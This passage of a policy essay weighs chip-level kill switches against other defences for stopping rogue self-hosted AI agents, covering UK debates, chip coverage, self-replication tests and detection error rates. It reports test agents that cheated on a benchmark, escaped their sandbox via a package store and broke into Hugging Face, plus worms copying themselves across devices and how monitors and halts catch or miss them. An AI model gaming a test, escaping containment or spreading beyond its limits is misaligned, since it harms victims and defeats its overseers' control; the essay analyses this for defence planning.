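If an agent has copied itself to 5,000 computers, no police force can visit them all. An authorizer with a list of them could refuse 5,000 renewals in one afternoon, but governments have found other ways to clean up large numbers of machines. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a spying program used by Chinese hackers, from about 4,250 American computers. The FBI had a court's permission and used a self-delete command that the hackers had built into the program. The computers kept working, and their owners didn't have to do anything.

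That method needs a flaw or a command in the malicious program, and a careful attacker might not leave one. Internet providers could still warn or disconnect their customers in bulk. For a mass halt, they would also have to tell the authorizer which customers were behind the 5,000 addresses. The override has an advantage if the attacker has left no way in, the register is accurate and disconnection isn't enough, but it would shut down 5,000 victims' chips.

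None of this applies to a general halt, so supporters could accept the whole argument and still keep one for an emergency in which nobody can find the machines. But they would then have to defend stopping everyone's agents, including those helping to fight the emergency.

### How defenders are coping with today's agents

Criminals are already using agents in large numbers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to company models. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all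 of them.

This is the best evidence for the third position, since it concerns real attacks and some of them used models that no company can withdraw. (The company that runs the model can close the resold accounts.) But victims did not prevent everything that good practice would have. Plenty of organisations install updates late and reuse passwords, and agents make it easy to try attacking all of them. The NCSC was already handling about four nationally significant incidents a week in April, according to a speech in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official record of a Commons debate in June.

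The agency's assessment also describes attacks up to now. It could soon be out of date, because models that match today's best closed ones will probably be available to download within months.

An incident in October shows how much an attack can depend on ordinary carelessness. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* that a malicious agent was looking for exposed language models, hijacking them and using them for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. An exposed model is one its owner has left open to anyone who finds its internet address. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting models.

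The owner of such a server can shut the agent out by blocking outside access or adding a password, then removing anything the agent has installed. Internet providers can block the mining traffic, and volunteers who scan the internet for exposed machines can warn the owners. These measures leave the owner with a working server, whereas an override would switch it off, and the agent could move on to another. Halting the attacker's own chip might not help much either, if the agent can use the hijacked models for its reasoning.

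The fix is simple, but it depends on tens of thousands of people who have already failed to take a basic precaution, and many of them may never read the warning.

### Defence by other people's agents

A careless owner might do better with an agent looking after the server. It could install updates the night they came out, notice a strange login at 3 a.m. and disconnect the machine before anyone woke up. Banks could use agents to question suspicious payments, and software companies could use them to find flaws before attackers do. Since most people aren't criminals, defenders should have far more agents and computing power in total. They can also use the best closed models, which an attacker who self-hosts can't.

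Vitalik Buterin made the general case for building defences in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He suggests judging technologies by whether they make attack or defence easier, and putting more effort into those that make defence easier. His examples include air filtering and vaccines against pandemics, and cryptography and more secure software against hackers. Good defences make people safer, and he thinks they also make free societies easier to sustain, because people who can protect themselves need a powerful central authority less. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and decentralised.

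Unlike an override, an air filter doesn't require an authorizer to decide who is dangerous. Buterin's argument therefore offers both an alternative to an override and a reason not to create an authority that controls one. But fitting filters in a country's schools and offices would take years, and a new generation of open-weight models arrives every few months. Buterin himself later proposed slowing AI hardware if defences weren't ready.

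It isn't clear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), argue that the answer can change as both sides invest more. Extra effort may favour attackers at first and defenders later. Software flaws are a good example. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a probability *p* of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of usable flaws is

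*Np*(1 − *p*)

This rises until *p* reaches one half and then falls to zero, because poor tools leave both sides fairly ignorant and excellent tools let the defender fix everything.

But a fix protects only the computers that have installed it. If a share *q* of them have, the number of usable flaws on an average computer becomes *Np*(1 − *pq*). For a program with 100 flaws:

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if every computer installs the fixes | Usable flaws if 80% do |
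|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

With perfect tools and slow updates, the attacker ends up with more than twice as many usable flaws as with poor tools. The model is crude because it assumes that defenders search before attackers strike and that both sides have equally good tools, when a self-hosting attacker's tools are usually somewhat worse. Still, it suggests that defenders should worry at least as much about installing fixes as about finding flaws. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, similarly says that using AI to find flaws protects key services only if someone can identify the affected systems and deploy the fixes.

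There is decent evidence that AI can write the fixes. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43. On average, each task took 45 minutes and cost about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws. Models have improved a great deal since then, which helps attackers as well. Applying fixes remains a problem in hospitals and factories, because some of their equipment is too old to update or can't be switched off for long.

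Defensive agents can also cause damage. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix. It spread so aggressively that it clogged the networks it was meant to protect, including one of the US Navy's. An agent that stays on its owner's network is much safer than one that repairs other people's computers, but it can do nothing about a neighbour's infected machine.

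People also have to be able to afford defensive agents, and a bank will have hundreds before a village clinic has any. In Britain, Baroness Northover, a Liberal Democrat peer, has proposed a free national service to help smaller firms recover from cyberattacks if they provide or supply essential services. Her amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). Such a service would probably do more for the weakest victims than an override, because it would help whether an agent, a person or a faulty update caused the damage.

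### Harm from information that gets out once

Outside defences work by blocking an agent's later steps, so they are less effective when the agent can do its harm in one step. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland accidentally published the names and workplaces of nearly 10,000 officers and staff. The file was online for less than three hours, but the chief constable later confirmed that dissident republicans, who have tried to kill officers, had a copy. An agent that stole a similar list and posted it online would do most of its damage with that one upload, since copies could not be recalled.

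The same is true of a secret key or a method for making a pathogen. DNA suppliers and the police may still catch an owner who tries to use the method, but the owner can pass it to others, and the more people who have it, the more likely those checks are to miss someone who tries to use it.

This is a good objection to the claim that other defences always suffice, but it gives little support to a selective halt, because the authorities would seldom suspect the right machine before the information got out. Withholding a licence afterwards would stop the agent from producing more, but wouldn't recall what the agent had already produced.

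A general halt fits the problem better. Suppose researchers discovered that a model already on thousands of private machines could design a dangerous pathogen. The authorities wouldn't know which owner might try it, so they could stop all the chips while suppliers updated their checks. The halt would need to be quick and cover nearly every chip that could run the model, since one exception might be enough for someone to design the pathogen. It would also be very hard to end, because the model would still be on those machines when the chips came back on.

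### Britain's argument over a kill switch

British politicians argued in 2026 over whether the state should have a last-resort power to shut down AI. In June, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed giving ministers this power through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The campaign group ControlAI worked on the proposal with him, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs from several parties signed the amendment.

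Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre had made available to essential services or a substantial number of people in Britain. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the system had contributed to a security or operational failure and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to infrastructure or severe harm to human life. The minister would have to give Parliament the reasons within seven days. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. An operator could ask the High Court to cancel any measures ministers imposed because it had broken these rules, or to award compensation.

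The power wouldn't reach a self-hosted agent, because its owner runs it on their own premises and doesn't offer it to the public. Sobel's own example, the Hugging Face break-in, was a different kind of case. He cited it in an article for PoliticsHome, where he urged the House of Lords to take up his proposal in the autumn.

Some MPs in the June debate worried about switches that other people control. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, warned that many imported Chinese components contained kill switches. Another speaker in Hansard said that Norway and Denmark had discovered them in hundreds of Chinese buses.

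In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords, calling them a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

The UK government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*. It argued that blocking models in Britain wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also said the switch would do little to protect Britain, because he expects superintelligent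 systems built in the United States to overwhelm the country anyway.

The Cabinet Office is right that an attack can come from a computer in any country, and a British minister can't close a data centre in Texas. A national switch would therefore be incomplete, but a country might still want to be able to stop the systems on its own soil. An override in chips sold worldwide would also partly avoid the problem. The government did not argue that Britain's other defences were good enough.

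The government was, however, trying to strengthen these defences. The House of Lords list of 4 September includes government amendments that would let ministers order providers of essential services to stop using, disable or remove a supplier's products if these posed a risk to national security. A minister could, for instance, order a water company to disconnect software that attackers were exploiting. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate. Because the power applies to the victim's systems, it would be useful wherever the attacking agent was running, but only if ministers found out about the weak product in time.

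Select committees wanted more. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a new law and a single AI regulator with power to punish companies. Sobel chairs that committee, but it didn't ask for a kill switch in the announcement. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to doing so. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt the deployment of AI and the lack of safeguards before a company releases a model it can't take back. The committee noted that most of the advanced models, open or closed, come from American and Chinese companies beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

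## Would a halt reach the agent?

An override can stop only the chips that have it, so how well it would work depends first on coverage, meaning how much of the hardware that could run a dangerous agent has a working override. Coverage is zero today because nobody sells chips with one. Putting the override in new chips could raise coverage, but the agent that supporters most want to stop may be running on an old server or a gaming card.

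### Most proposals leave out home computers

The main proposals for chip licensing concern data centres, though CNAS allowed for limited mechanisms on export-controlled consumer GPUs. The subtitle of RAND's 2024 paper proposing offline licensing, as given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers only to products in two American export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090. The researchers who proposed a sealed guarantee processor in 2025 thought governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs. According to CSIS, supporters of the Chip Security Act stress that their bill has always been about data-centre GPUs.

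Exempting gaming cards makes sense if the aim is to control training, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together and gaming cards are poorly suited to that. But running an agent takes only one machine, so these proposals would cover almost no agents on ordinary home computers, however long the scheme had been in force. The override would reach a self-hosted agent only if its owner used data-centre chips, as a company or a well-funded criminal group might.

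Export rules do cover a few consumer products. CSET lists three criteria: a chip's total performance, its performance density, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. A fast enough chip can fall under the rules even if its maker did not intend it for data centres. In October 2023 the United States restricted exports to China of the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card. A scheme that copied the export rules would therefore probably cover only the fastest gaming cards.

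It would also miss most ordinary processors, which can run models too, though more slowly. In January 2025 Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face, described a computer costing about $6,000, with two server processors and no GPU, that ran the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 at 6 to 8 tokens a second. At that speed, a task of 158,000 tokens, the average for Nanbeige's laptop model, would take about six hours. The MacBook that can hold a 284-billion-parameter model has no Nvidia chip either. Even phones can run small models. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that a 2.7-billion-parameter model produced about 21 tokens a second on the main processor of a high-end phone, and about 4 on a cheaper one. A model that small is unlikely to run a dangerous agent today.

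Extending the override to all this hardware would mean putting it in nearly every new computer, and perhaps in phones. It would also need the cooperation of every country that makes capable chips, which is easier to get now than it will be later. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies, so a few governments could impose a design on nearly all such chips. Ansari warns that this concentration is ending, and that developing the mechanisms could take about as long as the time left. Huawei already sells AI chips that it makes in China. Beijing might require an override in those, but an American authorizer couldn't use it.

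### Replacing the chips already sold

Suppose governments settled all this and every new machine carried the override. The machines already in use would still lack it. If owners replace a fifth of them each year, chosen at random, the share that carries the override after *n* years is

1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>

That gives 67% five years after the first chips go on sale and 89% after ten. If chip firms began work now and took the 18 months to 4 years that CNAS allowed, sales would start between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Two-thirds of machines would then carry the override between 2033 and 2035.

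If the total number of machines also grew by 20% a year, coverage after five years would be higher, at 87%, but the same number of old machines would remain with or without that growth. Of 100 million machines in use at the start, about 33 million would still be running without an override after five years and about 11 million after ten, and a malicious owner needs only one of them.

The formula also assumes that replaced machines go out of use, but many people sell their old ones. A firmware update could add a licence check to some older chips, but an owner planning an attack wouldn't install it.

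Old machines also become more dangerous as small models improve. A gaming card bought in 2026 will be able to run the best 30-billion-parameter model published in 2033, which will probably be far more capable than today's. Coverage counts only hardware able to run a dangerous agent, so each improvement in small models means that more machines without an override are counted. Coverage could therefore fall even in a year when millions of people bought machines with one.

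### Owners choose their hardware

The turnover example assumes that dangerous agents are spread evenly over the world's machines. A careless owner buys whatever is in the shops, but a malicious owner who knows about the override can look for a chip without one.

Suppose that half of all dangerous agents have malicious owners and half have careless ones, and that four out of five malicious owners avoid the override.

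| Share that the override could reach | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| All machines | 67% | 89% |
| Careless owners' agents | 67% | 89% |
| Malicious owners' agents | 13% | 18% |
| All dangerous agents | 40% | 54% |

Nobody knows what share of malicious owners would avoid the override, but if any do, it would reach careless owners' agents more often than malicious owners' agents. A careless owner would usually stop the agent if asked.

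A general halt would make the imbalance worse. If governments stopped every chip with an override after five years, they would stop two-thirds of the ordinary owners' agents, including those watching for attacks, and only 13% of the malicious ones.

Research on AI training gives some idea of what evasive owners would buy. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a developer who trains a large model on many small groups of chips to avoid registering any of them. The best choice was often Nvidia's A100 with 80 GB of memory, a data-centre chip first sold in 2020, because it is cheap, plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. Developers can also mix different types of chip. With this method, about $1.6 million of hardware would be enough to exceed the training limit in the strictest proposal Rahman found.

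Running a finished model is much easier to hide than training one. Five A100s together have 400 GB of memory, enough for the compressed version of DeepSeek's 552-billion-parameter model. The strictest proposal requires registration only above the equivalent of 16 H100s, so the owner of those five chips wouldn't have to register them.

Some attackers would still be careless about their hardware. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in November that some attackers were using resold access to company models, which the companies can cut off. People who take that risk for convenience might well run an agent on a new chip with an override. The override would then stop careless criminals, as many ordinary security measures do, but its supporters want it mainly as a backstop against determined ones.

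A determined owner who could get only a new chip might try to break its override. People with physical access have defeated protections in chips on sale, and Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that Nvidia considers advanced physical attacks outside the scope of its protections. Those protections guard data and don't enforce licences, so their failure is only indirect evidence about an override. Nobody has yet tested Petrie's scattered blocks against a real attacker. Petrie designed the blocks to prevent unlocking in bulk, but a single owner can spend months on one chip or buy one that somebody else has unlocked.

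### Television boxes

The cheapest computers that might run an agent are internet-connected household gadgets. Zhou and Freeman (October 2026), both of Anthropic, wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They define the danger as a model that sets itself up on a new device and keeps spreading without human control, and they point out that nobody could switch off the resulting network from one central place.

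Researchers tested parts of an AI worm's behavior separately. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model got itself running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar device. This ability is the biggest difference between an AI worm and ordinary malware, which has to be prepared in advance for each kind of machine. When small models left notes for later copies of themselves, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

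For another test, the researchers bought 15 TV boxes at about $55 each. Each box has only 4 GB of memory, so they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across all 15. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, so a task of 158,000 tokens would take nearly five days.

In the last test, the researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, planted a worm on one, and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving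 at their past rate.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limits the researchers acknowledged. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so real devices would probably be harder to take over. The model directing the worm was too big to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server. The forecast for the end of the year is a rough estimate. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" because the researchers' own software launched the programs and told them to spread. The researchers wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as quoted by Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

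The missing login is a fairly small flaw, because many off-brand TV boxes do ship with a port like that open. The separate server is a bigger one, because the copying would have stopped if the authorities had halted the server's chips. The experiment therefore doesn't yet show a worm that an override in data-centre chips would miss. The override would miss the worm if a model small enough to run on the devices could direct the spread itself.

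Very small models are a long way from that. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home, with three rules and a list of three devices it was allowed to use. It followed the rules, but then sent a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and, according to the post's summary, doesn't exist. This was one evening's test of one old model, but it suggests that a capable agent would need a larger model, either fitted onto such a device or split among many of them.

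A large network of them would still be fairly weak. A botnet is a group of infected devices that a criminal controls remotely. One called Kimwolf has infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s. The TV-box test gives a similar figure. Two million boxes make about 133,000 groups of 15, which at 0.39 tokens a second each would produce 52,000 tokens a second, the same as 2,600 laptops. In practice they would produce less, because boxes in different homes exchange data more slowly than boxes on one network.

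Such a network would be far too slow for urgent work but could do many slow jobs at once. At five days a task, 133,000 copies would finish more than 26,000 tasks a day, which could mean a lot of fraudulent emails or attempted logins.

It would also take about nine weeks to grow from one device to two million, if each of the 21 doublings takes three days. During that time, internet providers could notice large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and cut off the infected customers. Zhou and Freeman want people to make devices harder to infect but also to prepare for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay" (quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026).

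An override would help little here because the makers of these boxes are among the companies least likely to install one properly. A firm that sells a $55 device with no password has already ignored much simpler security advice. Regulators could ban imports of boxes without an override, but banning boxes with open ports would do more good.

### When the agent is on a victim's machine

An agent that spreads by breaking into computers, as the Toronto worm did, runs on its victims' chips. The override may cover these chips better than it covers the attacker's own hardware, because the attacker can choose which chips to buy but not which chips the victims own. Zhou and Freeman call data-centre GPUs an obvious and valuable target for such a worm, and the main proposals would cover those chips.

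But every halt would then also harm a victim whose hardware the agent is using. If a university's GPUs are running both a worm and a medical study, refusing to license those GPUs stops both. How much the victim loses depends on where the override is. An override in a separate AI chip would leave the rest of the computer working. If the same chip also runs the display, the screen may go blank. An override in the main processor would stop the whole computer.

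A halt aimed at an agent that spread like Kimwolf could stop computers a government relies on, including some in the ministry that ordered it. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Kimwolf was surprisingly common in government and corporate networks. It got in partly through residential proxies, services that pass other people's internet traffic through home connections, and then searched the local network for more devices to infect.

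The attacker loses much less, because halting one victim's chip stops only one copy of the worm. To stop the worm, someone would have to halt copies faster than it made new ones, and it could learn to target mainly machines without an override. The Toronto worm had only a handful of GPU machines, but a worm on thousands of networks would have far more.

Most victims would clean their machines if someone told them about the agent, so a halt is easiest to justify when the owner can't be reached and the machine is doing serious damage. Even then, an internet provider may be able to disconnect the machine instead, though a disconnected machine can still carry on with local work. The authorizer would also need a quick way to restore licences once the owner had removed the agent, or the machine would stay halted unnecessarily.

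If the authorizer routinely halted any chip that ran a rogue agent, an attacker could plant such an agent on a competitor's computers to get them switched off. The competitor would then have to prove that it was the victim, perhaps without the machines that held the evidence.

### What partial coverage would deny an attacker

Supporters can reply that the override only needs to reach the most powerful chips. An attacker left with gaming cards and TV boxes is much less dangerous than one with a rack of new data-centre GPUs. Nolan reports that some frontier models probably have more than 5 trillion parameters and can run only in data centres. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a model that size would take up about 2.5 terabytes and need at least 32 H100s to hold it. If someone stole such a model, or a company published one, an override in data-centre chips could prevent most attackers from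 running it.

Losing the best hardware matters most for attacks that need a lot of computing power at once. An agent trying to find unknown flaws in well-defended software may need the best model available. One that has to outpace a security team needs a fast chip, and an attacker who wants thousands of agents working together needs many fast chips. Without the best hardware, these attacks would be slower or smaller, and defenders who still had it would have an advantage.

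The amount of computing power matters little for an attack that a single agent could carry out slowly. An agent running on a laptop could write to an elderly person every day for a month and talk them out of their savings. If a model that fits on a gaming card can produce instructions for making a pathogen, it doesn't matter that a larger model could produce them faster.

Keeping an attacker off large servers also limits capability less as time passes. Models that fit on home machines trail the best closed ones by perhaps a year or more, so the restriction delays what a single agent can do by about that long. The limit on the number of agents lasts longer, since an attacker with one gaming card can't run a thousand agents at full speed however good the models get. Supporters can add that the old unlocked chips will wear out and fall further behind new ones.

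Rahman points out that frontier-scale data centres use too much power and space to hide, so a government could stop one on its own territory without an override by cutting the electricity. The override would help most with private racks of a few to a few dozen data-centre chips, which are powerful enough to run the best open-weight models and small enough to fit in a rented warehouse. Their owners are also the ones most able to stock up on old A100s before the override is introduced.

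## Would a halt come in time and hit the right machine?

Even if a dangerous agent is running on a chip with a working override, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI agent is causing it, identify the machine and order a halt. Then the chip's licence has to run out. Shorter licences speed up only that last step. The others depend on investigation, and investigators who rush are more likely to stop the wrong machine.

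### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented example of these delays is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to its technical report, OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a program through a particular flaw. No model has solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could use Artifactory to leave one another messages and reach the internet.

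OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records: two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

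The agents first got private data out of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command on one of the servers that afternoon. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one isolated program to having administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters (groups of linked servers). Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. They had been inside its systems for about two and a half days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

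Hugging Face had detected the break-in with a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real threats from everyday alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When the company announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

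On 19 July, OpenAI's security software raised an alert because agents were attacking OpenAI's own network. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, before they knew of any link to Hugging Face. They discovered the link on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, they might have run for longer.

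| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face notices the attack and shuts the agents out | About 2.5 days |
| Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system was responsible | 3 more days |
| OpenAI finds evidence that the agents were its own | 4 more days |
| OpenAI starts stopping the tests | 5.5 hours after its own alert, the day before it made the connection |

Some attacks take far longer to uncover. Russian spies hid a backdoor in SolarWinds software updates from March 2020, and nobody found it until December. The United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, though American intelligence had reportedly reached that view within about a month. An authorizer who knew which country was responsible still could not have worked out from that alone which chip to halt.

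### What earlier warnings could have changed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. On 27 June its security software detected something probing the research network. The staff on duty traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory.

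OpenAI took Artifactory offline, fixed the flaw that had given the agents administrator access, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet by another route just after midnight, so the pause didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the system reads the models' written reasoning, where the agents were often open about cheating. But OpenAI made the claim already knowing what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues didn't test it because OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope of their investigation. An alert also won't help if staff let the agents continue, as they did in June. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

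It can also carry out that decision much faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the system fails, the models' output stops, much as a licensed chip stops when renewals fail.

The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. In July, about 205 hours passed between the first theft of Hugging Face's data and OpenAI's first move to stop the agents, and less than six of those hours came after the alert. If the alert had come just as late, even an instant switch would have shortened that time by less than 3%.

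The speed of the switch would have mattered if the warning had come earlier. Suppose the alert had come 24 hours before the break-in and staff had taken an hour to decide. Control Room would have stopped the agents almost 23 hours before the break-in. If OpenAI had instead relied on refusing to renew a one-day licence on a busy chip, the chance of stopping them in time would have been 96%. With a seven-day licence, it would have been about 14%.

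If OpenAI had instead refused to renew a one-day licence when the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers, the licence would have lasted another 12 hours on average. By then the agents had almost finished taking over the clusters.

During the attack, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 on 12 July, apparently by accident. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code the next day. A selective halt that misses a few copies of an agent could likewise let those copies continue an attack.

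Halting the chips also wouldn't remove what the agents had left on other computers. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a stolen key and some code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access.

### Why a private machine would be harder

In this case, OpenAI controlled the machines, kept records of what the agents did and wanted to stop them, but it still took until 29 July to find and shut down one little-used version of the research model. A malicious owner would not investigate an alert, hand over the agent's records or contact the victim to share information.

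Investigators would have to start with the victim's evidence, which may point to somebody else's computer. The OpenAI agents took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online without a login. They used it as a base for the attack and sent other requests through a public screenshot service. An authorizer that halted the chip behind the most obvious internet address might have stopped the Modal customer's work and left the agents running. Hugging Face instead asked Modal to shut the agents out.

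A self-hosted agent would probably do less damage than OpenAI's agents did in the same time. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once, on models more capable than any that fit on a gaming card. A single agent at home would be slower, which would give investigators more time, but it would also produce less traffic and so be harder to notice. The OpenAI agents sent so much traffic that they crashed Artifactory, which led staff to discover that agents had taken it over.

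### Who is responsible?

Officials may have to decide what to do before they know whether they are dealing with an AI agent. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise, begun in spring 2025, about such an emergency. The 50 participants played the president's top national security advisers. Seven were current or former senior American officials, ten were current or former government staff and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

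In the first half of the game, the players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

In every run, the participants debated who was to blame, and the responses they favoured depended on the answer. If China had done it, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, the participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they saw a need to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week might have ruled out the right response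 a week later.

The participants also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A selective halt could be another if investigators had traced the attack to particular chips, because those chips would need stopping whether a spy or a rogue agent was using them. A general halt would be much riskier, because if the attackers turned out to be people working by hand, it would stop the defenders' agents but not the attack.

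The exercise gives some support for an override. In every run, participants wanted a way to shut down particular vehicles, robots and control systems, and doubted that the government could manage a wide-scale shutdown. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the products. Two groups also discussed the risks to security and civil rights. But Smith and colleagues didn't test a hardware override. They also wrote the one-week wait for an answer into the scenario, and a real investigation could take much longer.

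### Five thousand false alarms

The authorities could try to save time by searching for dangerous agents before any victim complained, but almost all the agents they checked would be harmless.

Suppose that there are 50 million self-hosted agents and 50 of them are dangerous. A detector catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the rest. It therefore flags about 48 dangerous agents and 5,000 harmless ones. If the authorizer halted them all, the share of halts that hit a dangerous agent would be

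47.5 / (47.5 + 5,000) ≈ 0.9%

These numbers are invented, but any search for something this rare has the same problem. For half of the halts to stop a rogue agent, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless agent in a million.

Those 5,000 false alarms also come from a single search. If the detector ran every day and its mistakes fell at random, it would wrongly flag about 1.8 million owners at least once a year. But it would probably keep flagging the same unusual agents, so fewer owners would be affected, but some would have their chips halted repeatedly.

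A second check would help. The table assumes that it also catches 95% of the dangerous agents that reach it.

| Second check | Harmless agents halted | Dangerous agents halted | Share of halts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 48 | 1% |
| Clears 90% of harmless agents | 500 | 45 | 8% |
| Clears 99% of harmless agents | 50 | 45 | 47% |
| Clears 99.99% of harmless agents | 0 or 1 | 45 | 99% |

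The last row shows the result if the second check were as good as the first and their mistakes were unrelated. That is unlikely, because a security company's agent that tests its clients' defences behaves much like a criminal's, and both checks could easily flag it by mistake. A better second check would look for different evidence, such as a complaint from a victim or proof that the client had agreed to the test.

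OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several checks the company uses on its own systems: probes of the model's internal activity, a second model that reviews the first, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

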